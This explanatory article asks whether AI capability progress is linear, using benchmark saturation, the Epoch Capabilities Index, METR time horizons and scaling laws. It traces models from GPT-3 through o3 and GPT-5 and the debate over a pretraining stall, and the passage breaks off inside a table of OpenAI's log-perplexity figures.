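# Is steady, linear AI progress a sound assumption for forecasting? The 2020–2024 capability jump and what followed

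## What "linear progress" means and how AI progress is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write, answer questions, produce code and, more recently, carry out long tasks on its own. These models improved very quickly in the first half of the 2020s. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, could continue a passage fluently but struggled with arithmetic. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, solved hard problems in mathematics and programming. Many people who followed this progress came to expect each new model to improve on the last by a similar amount, and some policies are based on the same unstated expectation.

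Linear progress means equal gains over equal periods, and a forecast that assumes it can be too low or too high. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people tend to predict a straight line where the real change is exponential, so policymakers risk underestimating what is coming. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, the policy researcher Leicht (2024) raised roughly the opposite concern, that a plateau could catch governments off guard. The hard part of testing either warning is deciding how to measure progress, which has to be done first.

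### How developers build a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives text and predicts the next piece, usually a word or part of a word. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but rather bad at following instructions.

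Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes what a model can do. Human raters compare answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer.

Developers can also use more computation while the model is answering, by having it write out long intermediate working before it gives a result. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, began the line of "reasoning models" trained to do this. CFG, a European think tank, lists this longer working and human feedback among the methods behind a shift away from relying on pretraining alone. Gains in a frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given date) may therefore come from any of these stages, and a graph of its abilities does not show which.

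### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers or an automatic way of checking solutions. A model's score is usually the share of problems it gets right. Developers publish a batch of scores with every release, but these are hard to turn into a long-run trend because benchmarks saturate. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the test no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

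Scores on one test are also a poor guide to scores on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores of 2015, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018 models were beating humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

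Saturation also distorts how progress looks. If three successive models score 90%, 95% and 97.5%, the gain shrinks from five percentage points to two and a half, which looks like a slowdown. But the error rate halves each time, which looks like steady progress. We can't tell from the scores alone which description is better.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

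$$y = a + bt$$

Here $a$ is the starting value, $t$ the time and $b$ the gain per period. With a start of 10 and a gain of 10 a year, the series runs 10, 20, 30, 40, 50.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. With a doubling time $d$,

$$y = a \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

and a start of 10 that doubles yearly gives 10, 20, 40, 80, 160.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out almost exponential, slows after a midpoint $m$ and levels off at a ceiling $K$, with $r$ setting how fast it climbs:

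$$y = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-m)}}$$

With a ceiling of 100 and $r = 1$, the yearly values are 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98. The curve steepens until the midpoint, here 50, which is called the inflection point, and then flattens.

The linear and exponential series above have the same first two values. The logistic series more than doubles in each of its first three steps, much as an exponential series would. Early data can fit curves that later diverge widely, which is a problem for any attempt to extrapolate AI progress from a few years of data.

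"Linear" is also a stronger claim than "continuous", which only means free of sudden jumps. The doubling series is continuous but far from linear, so evidence that AI has made no sudden leap doesn't show that next year's gain will equal this year's. A steady average doesn't rule out jumps either. The series 10, 10, 10, 40, 40, 40, 70 gains an average of 10 a year, but the whole increase comes in two jumps.

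### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model and so outlasts the saturation of any one of them. It borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a logistic curve:

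$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI). $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

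The statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the real scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the result includes no built-in trend over time. Because many models have taken both older and newer tests, the fit can place models on the same scale even if they have no tests in common.

The unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. The scale has no maximum and no meaningful zero, so scores can be compared by difference but not by percentage, and a score of 150 does not mean "15% better" than 130. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

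The "in theory" matters because the equal steps come from the logistic formula, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. A different S-shape would space the models somewhat differently. The data are better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is. Ho and colleagues, whose paper set out an early version of the method, also concede that no single number captures everything a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that involved images.

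### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate (50% unless otherwise noted). METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. The easiest tasks take seconds. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a human programmer needs about eight hours for one of the hard ones, which is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips.

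METR then runs the model several times on each task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it next fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human takes. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and a model usually finishes much sooner. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The figure also applies only to software tasks. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

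METR's task suite is weakest on long tasks. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Like any other benchmark, the suite saturates, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### One stretch of progress on two scales

From GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score on the index of Epoch AI rose by about 24 points, from 126 to 150. Over the same period the time horizon in the January table of METR went from 3.5 minutes to 214, a rise of about 60-fold. Two models from in between, with ECI values from a list by Epoch AI, help to show the shape:

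| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 60 | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 121 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 | 5.9 |

Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks linear on ECI but sharply accelerating in METR's time horizons, which are measured in minutes. On a graph of ECI against date, a straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of about 145 and o3 a score of 147, close to their actual scores. A straight line between the same two models' time horizons gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 175 minutes, nearly three times what METR measured. The gain in minutes from o3 to GPT-5, released less than four months apart, was larger than the total gain by language models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

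They are nearly the same graph, though. The last column of the table rises in step with the ECI, at about four points per doubling. Ho and colleagues tested this relation directly, fitting a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, and got an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit):

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

On the original capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula converts these scores to time horizons of roughly 4 minutes and 180 minutes. Adding a fixed amount to the capability score multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, so progress across the same models can be linear in capability score and exponential in time horizon.

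The exact conversion rate between ECI points and doublings of METR's time horizon is less certain. On METR's earlier set of tasks, GPT-4's time horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 138, a rise of only about 26-fold. That gives five ECI points per doubling, which matches Epoch AI's figure for when the index launched. In the newer table, METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements.

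Ignoring the scale of measurement leads to odd claims about AI progress. O'Neill and colleagues take a horizon that doubles every seven months and conclude that AI systems become over three times "more capable" each year, and by 2030 roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. But the 5,000-fold growth would be in the length of tasks the systems can complete. At four or five ECI points per doubling, that growth equals 50 or 60 points, a bit more than twice the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That would be an enormous advance, but few people would call it 5,000-fold. Epoch AI says there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement, so a forecast of "steady" progress means little unless the forecaster names the measure.

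### Inputs, capability and use

People also use "progress" to mean growth in inputs such as money, chips and electricity, which need not match growth in capability. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computation used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Capability, as measured by the ECI or the time horizon, is a result of those inputs. Leicht points out that even linear returns in capability take ever more expensive computing power. Linear capability gains may therefore require spending to grow exponentially.

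According to METR, doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work an employer can hand over to it, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human labour to fix. The test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Second Thoughts cites METR's 16-point scale of "messiness", on which the longer tasks average 3.2 and none exceeds 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

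### Leicht's case against planning on a smooth path

In August 2024, a month before o1 was released, Leicht argued mostly about whether progress is smooth, although he criticized linearity in his title. He saw two ways progress could stall. Investors might lose patience with unprofitable systems whose costs kept rising, or the prevailing technique might prove unsuited to important tasks, such as those requiring a system to act on its own, and researchers would have to switch to another. He expected any such plateau to be temporary, since cheaper computing and better algorithms would at some point make investment attractive again.

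Leicht worries about the plateau itself. With few striking new products, politicians relax, and industry presses them to cut rules to restart growth. People who warned of fast-rising risks seem to have raised a false alarm and lose credibility for their next warning. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and energy supply grows. Leicht argues that if today's language models had arrived when computing was already 100 times more cost-efficient, capabilities would have risen much faster and legislators would have had far less time to react. Businesses that had built AI into their services during the plateau would also adopt the next generation immediately, despite its flaws.

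He therefore advises advocates to hedge their predictions and say openly that a plateau is possible. He also advises governments to put less weight on any particular forecast and more on the staff, technical access and tools that regulators need to follow the field.

The argument is one-sided as a guide to forecasting. Fast progress in it almost always follows a pause, and acceleration without a pause hardly appears. The second piece of advice would still apply in that case, because regulators would need the same staff and access, only sooner.

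## From GPT-3 to o3: the capability jump of 2020–2024

The case for expecting smooth progress dates largely from January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that language models improve predictably as they grow. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained many small models, varying the number of parameters (a model's internal numbers) and the amounts of text and computation. They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token (a piece of text). The loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text or computation, as long as the other two were not in short supply. Design choices such as the depth of the network made little difference.

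### The scaling law step by step

For computation, the fitted curve is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the computation spent on training and $C_c$ a constant. This is a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Suppose a developer spends 100 times more computation. The constant stays the same, so the new loss is the old one multiplied by

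$$100^{-0.05} = 10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$$

That is a fall of about a fifth. A second fall of a fifth takes another hundredfold increase, to 10,000 times the original amount, and halving the loss takes about a million times.

The table below applies the formula to GPT-3's training computation and to smaller and larger amounts. The last column converts the loss $L$ into $e^{-L}$, the probability that a model typically gives to the actual next token.

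| Training computation | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of GPT-3's | 2.22 | 11% |
| GPT-3's | 1.76 | 17% |
| 100 times GPT-3's | 1.40 | 25% |
| 10,000 times GPT-3's | 1.11 | 33% |

The loss falls by less at each step (0.46, then 0.36, then 0.29), which looks like diminishing returns, but the probability rises by slightly more at each step. As with ECI points and minutes of time horizon, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. On either scale, though, steady gains require computation to grow exponentially. O'Neill and colleagues report that it doubles every five to six months, so a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

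The formula can't hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they pointed out that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later researchers often add a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because even a perfect model could not predict exactly what a writer will put next. More computation reduces only the loss above this floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experiments give different slopes. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is no accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Forecasters who extend the curve rely on a pattern that has held so far, without a theory of where it ends.

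### GPT-3 (2020)

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type and over 100 times more than GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia, using about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). The loss stayed close to the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude of computation.

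The new ability was few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model learns the task without further training. GPT-2 mostly could not do this, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples in the prompt, against an earlier record of 68%. Other researchers had recently predicted a plateau from a single pair of models. Doubling model size had added only 1.5 points on that test, and they concluded that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3's result proved them wrong the same year.

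GPT-3 still scored lower than specialised systems on many tests. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 29.9%, while an 11-billion-parameter model trained for such questions scored 36.6%.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which researchers found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. Several were already optimistic that the trend would continue for much larger models.

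### Chinchilla and instruction tuning (2022)

Kaplan and colleagues had also recommended that a developer with ten times more computation make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Developers mostly followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but, like GPT-3, was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached a different rule. Parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times more computation should buy a model about 3.2 times larger and about 3.2 times more text. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

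$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and $E$ is the floor on the loss. If the text term is large, adding parameters does little to reduce the total loss. Kaplan and colleagues missed this partly because they trained every model on the same schedule and used losses from partway through training. A run planned to be short would have reached a lower loss on the same text. Their data therefore understated how well models do on small amounts of text and made extra text look less necessary for large models.

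To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, Gopher 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Guessing gives 25%, and experts average about 90%. In 2021, competitive forecasters had expected the best score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, so Chinchilla was more than a year ahead of their forecast. Its advantage over Gopher came from dividing the computation better between model size and training text, which a forecast based on computation alone would have missed.

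The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget. Developers often train on far more tokens than this, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

Also in March 2022, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) showed how to get better answers from GPT-3 itself. The researchers had contractors write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to get GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

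Human raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had helpful examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, yet Ouyang and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helped users more than making a model 100 times larger. Scores on standard tests improved much less, and some fell, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

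### ChatGPT and GPT-4 (November 2022 and March 2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series, with similar training on human feedback, and anyone could use it for free on a web page. For many people, it was the first language model they had used.

A month later, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported how GPT-3.5 did on the multiple-choice part of the US exam for lawyers. GPT-3.5 reached the passing rate in two subject categories, better than the researchers had expected. They thought it quite possible that a model would pass the exam within 18 months.

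In March 2023, less than three years after GPT-3, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 67.0% on a set of short programming problems, compared with 70.0% and 48.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also accepted images as input.

OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training computation, but it reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the computation. It also predicted the success rate on many of the programming problems from models trained with at most 1/1,000. But GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems, and OpenAI said some abilities remained hard to predict. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on one test where larger models had been doing worse.

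The bar exam result was also less impressive than it sounded. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez (2023) that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July, and at the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. OpenAI placed GPT-4 below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. In blind comparisons, raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on only 70% of prompts.

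### The flat year after GPT-4

On the ECI, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next model to set a record, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for as long as GPT-4. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

The exact amount of progress in that year is uncertain. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of about 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.9, so a comparison starting there would show a rise of almost five points. Weaker models were certainly improving while the top score hardly moved, as developers learned to build better small models. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, scored 109.7. Its April 2024 Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, about an eighth as many, scored 116.3.

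Then the top score rose quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 in June 2024, an updated version reached 134.3 in October, and OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December. After rising 0.3 points in almost a year, the record had risen 16 points in under ten months. A straight line through the records of March 2023 and February 2024 would have given less than 127 for December 2024. A line from March 2023 to December 2024 gives about 149 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, but only about 156 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The choice of start and end dates can therefore matter more than the choice of a straight line.

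### o1 and o3 (September and December 2024)

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1 kept improving with more of this training and more time to think before answering. It ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming, where GPT-4 had been below the 5th. OpenAI also reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad and outscored people with PhDs on a set of science questions.

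The gains were uneven. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on the ARC-AGI benchmark, found that o1 had only modest scores on the benchmark's abstract puzzles. Roughly half of the 16-point gain in 2024 also came without reasoning models, since the best model without this kind of training, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored about 135 in December.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. The released version, which may have differed from the one OpenAI showed in December, scored more than four points above o1 on the ECI. o3 got 93% on MMLU, which was close to saturated by then. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train o1 or o3, and Epoch AI lists no estimate for o3.

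### Did the jump have one-off causes?

The MMLU score rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4 in under three years. The next numbered model could not make a similar leap on MMLU, though it was natural to expect one, because only 14 points were left. The jump arguably set unrealistic expectations more generally, because it depended on conditions that could not recur: small early budgets, unused web text, long gaps between releases and the arrival of a chat interface.

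A hundredfold increase in computation is affordable when the first model is cheap. If prices stayed the same, a developer that began with a $10 million model would need $1 billion for the first hundredfold increase and $100 billion for the next. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million took the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise the share to only about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. CSET also saw early signs that the growth of computation was slowing.

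Training compute continued to grow, however, until at least mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 1,600 times GPT-3's total. That is a doubling roughly every six months, the same pace as before. Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative, but it would have to be far too high for the growth to have stopped.

The link between computation and rank did weaken. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored three points higher on the ECI, with an estimated eighth of the computation (also a speculative figure). In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly above Grok 4 with about 1% of its estimated computation. Similarly, CSET had noticed that record success rates in programming were above its projections because people had found better ways to use existing models. So the cost argument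 is right about the price of repeating the same step, but its estimate of how much developers can gain by other means is too low.

OpenAI had more text than it needed to train GPT-3, and used less than half of the filtered web pages it had collected. Under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in computation would need only about 3.5 times as much text, compared with ten times as much under the Chinchilla rule. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. They warned that this was far more than developers were then using.

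This cause best fits the description "one-off". A developer can go from using a small part of the web to using most of it only once, and a stall in pretraining did follow. But overall progress on the index did not stall. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning training somewhat, because the slower trend includes GPT-4's flat year and stops in February 2025, after which Epoch AI counts every model as a reasoning model. Still, the record rose by about 20 points in the year and a half between o1 and Claude Fable 5, when a forecaster who looked only at the supply of text would have expected little progress.

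GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. But most of the public first encountered these models through ChatGPT, less than four months before GPT-4, so they experienced nearly three years of progress as two quick steps. Anyone who took that as the normal pace was bound to be disappointed, as many were by GPT-5.

The gaps between releases affect how large each step looks, but not how fast capabilities improve. Epoch AI found that the time horizon on METR's earlier set of tasks grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, somewhat more than from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that both gains were consistent with the long-term trend. In both cases the horizon doubled every six to seven months. Releases have since become much more frequent. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a record on the ECI, on average less than eight weeks apart, and each raised it by about two points. A person who tries every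 new model sees small improvements, even though the yearly total is larger than it was in 2023.

**ChatGPT's chat interface revealed abilities that models already had.** Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as answering questions about code, but it needed more careful prompting. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after training on human feedback. MMLU scores also show no leap to match the public's surprise at ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored only about two points higher than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The surprise came largely from the public getting access to such a model for the first time, which could happen only once.

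The training behind the interface later produced further gains. InstructGPT mostly made GPT-3's abilities easier to use, while o1 did well on competition problems that GPT-4 could hardly solve. Reinforcement learning may have taught o1 new skills or brought out existing ones that nobody had managed to prompt, but either way, scores rose a great deal. The worry about small early budgets may apply here too. OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning o1 needed, but it made up only a tiny share of InstructGPT's training. If o1 started from a similarly small base, the first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning cost much less than the next one will.

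## The pretraining stall of 2023–2025

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the preview of o1, people were arguing over whether AI progress was ending. Journalists reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than its developers had hoped, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Until then, developers had relied on scaling, which means training larger models with more text and computation. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines now declared scaling dead.

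### The "wall" debate

Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* gives a good sample of the sceptics' case. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called it "just a fantasy" that continued scaling would turn them into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans generally. Scott Stevenson, head of the legal AI company Spellbook, thought some laboratories had relied far too much on feeding models more language. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to hit a limit. The article went further, describing performance in general as showing signs of a plateau.

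Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early champion of scaling, made the narrower claim at a research conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. He reasoned that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. He expected researchers to find other ways forward.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" on 14 November, without elaborating. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggested human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. This did not contradict Sutskever, because Amodei was extrapolating overall capability and Sutskever was talking about one stage of training, but the public debate mostly ignored the distinction.

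Judged by the ECI, the claim of a general plateau was wrong when it appeared. The record score was rising rapidly in 2024 and had reached 136.6 in September with OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model. But Epoch AI created the index later, so nobody could consult it during the debate.

### GPT-4.5 (February 2025)

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*, saw it as showing both the power and the limits of pretrained models. Many others were disappointed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told *Transformer* he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and called this "a big disaster" from the company's perspective.

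GPT-4.5 looks better in Epoch AI's scores. It got 137.6, over 11 points more than GPT-4 and the highest score of any model that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning. That was two points above the trend line for such models. It also beat the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6, by three points, although we can't tell from a general index which was better at programming.

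GPT-4.5 disappointed users because stronger models were already available. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length and scored 141.8, three days before GPT-4.5. OpenAI's own o1 had scored 142.7, and its small o3-mini 141.5. GPT-4.5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 but looked like a step backwards from the best models available. The disappointment was reasonable for a customer choosing a model, but it was weaker evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working.

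### Text, chips and cheaper gains

Sceptics most often blamed the stall on a shortage of text. The shortage did constrain scaling up pretraining as before, as the Chinchilla rule implied, but labs also had other good reasons not to attempt a much larger run in 2025.

One reason for the stall was that developers did not have enough chips. According to Transformer, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 training chips (GPUs) at the start of 2025, and that a run of this size would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. By one estimate, 44% of the company's computing power was already going to running models for users, so the run would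 have left almost none for researchers' experiments.

Leaked figures on GPT-4 suggest an even larger requirement. OpenAI reportedly trained that model on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so using 100 times more computation in the same time would take

$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 100}{3} \approx 830{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

which is more than OpenAI had. Developers also lacked buildings large enough to hold that many chips. Only xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought big enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and other companies would have had to link several data centres, which is less efficient.

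The computing capacity required is a problem for anyone who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a fixed schedule. Training a model 100 times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires almost fivefold growth each year, which he thinks might be feasible.

For a time, reasoning training also gave companies gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was waiting for reasoning to "catch up to log-linear returns". When returns are log-linear, each tenfold increase in spending brings the same gain. Pretraining had long been at that stage, but reasoning training was new enough that small investments still brought large gains, so it made sense to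 spend there first.

GPT-5 fits this explanation well. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less computation to train it than GPT-4.5, the first such reversal in the GPT series. OpenAI has not published either figure, but a speculative estimate puts GPT-5 at an eighth of Grok 4's total, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a sixteenth of what the old pattern required. Transformer argues that OpenAI could not have had an efficient model of the size the old pattern required ready by the summer of 2025, but could have had a better reasoning model.

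If the main causes were a shortage of chips and the availability of cheap alternatives to pretraining, the stall was likely to be temporary. Companies were building larger data centres, and Epoch AI's researchers thought post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Even so, Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. A shortage of text would be harder to overcome, so it mattered a good deal which explanation was right.

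### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a graph of the company's pretraining results since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, the same prediction error that the scaling laws describe. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

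The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are much lower than the GPT-3 losses in the earlier table, and the two sets are not comparable.

The table below converts the values OpenAI and Microsoft have stated, assuming they use natural logarithms, as researchers usually do. Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on the same text with OpenAI's permission.

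| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI's best stated value in 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

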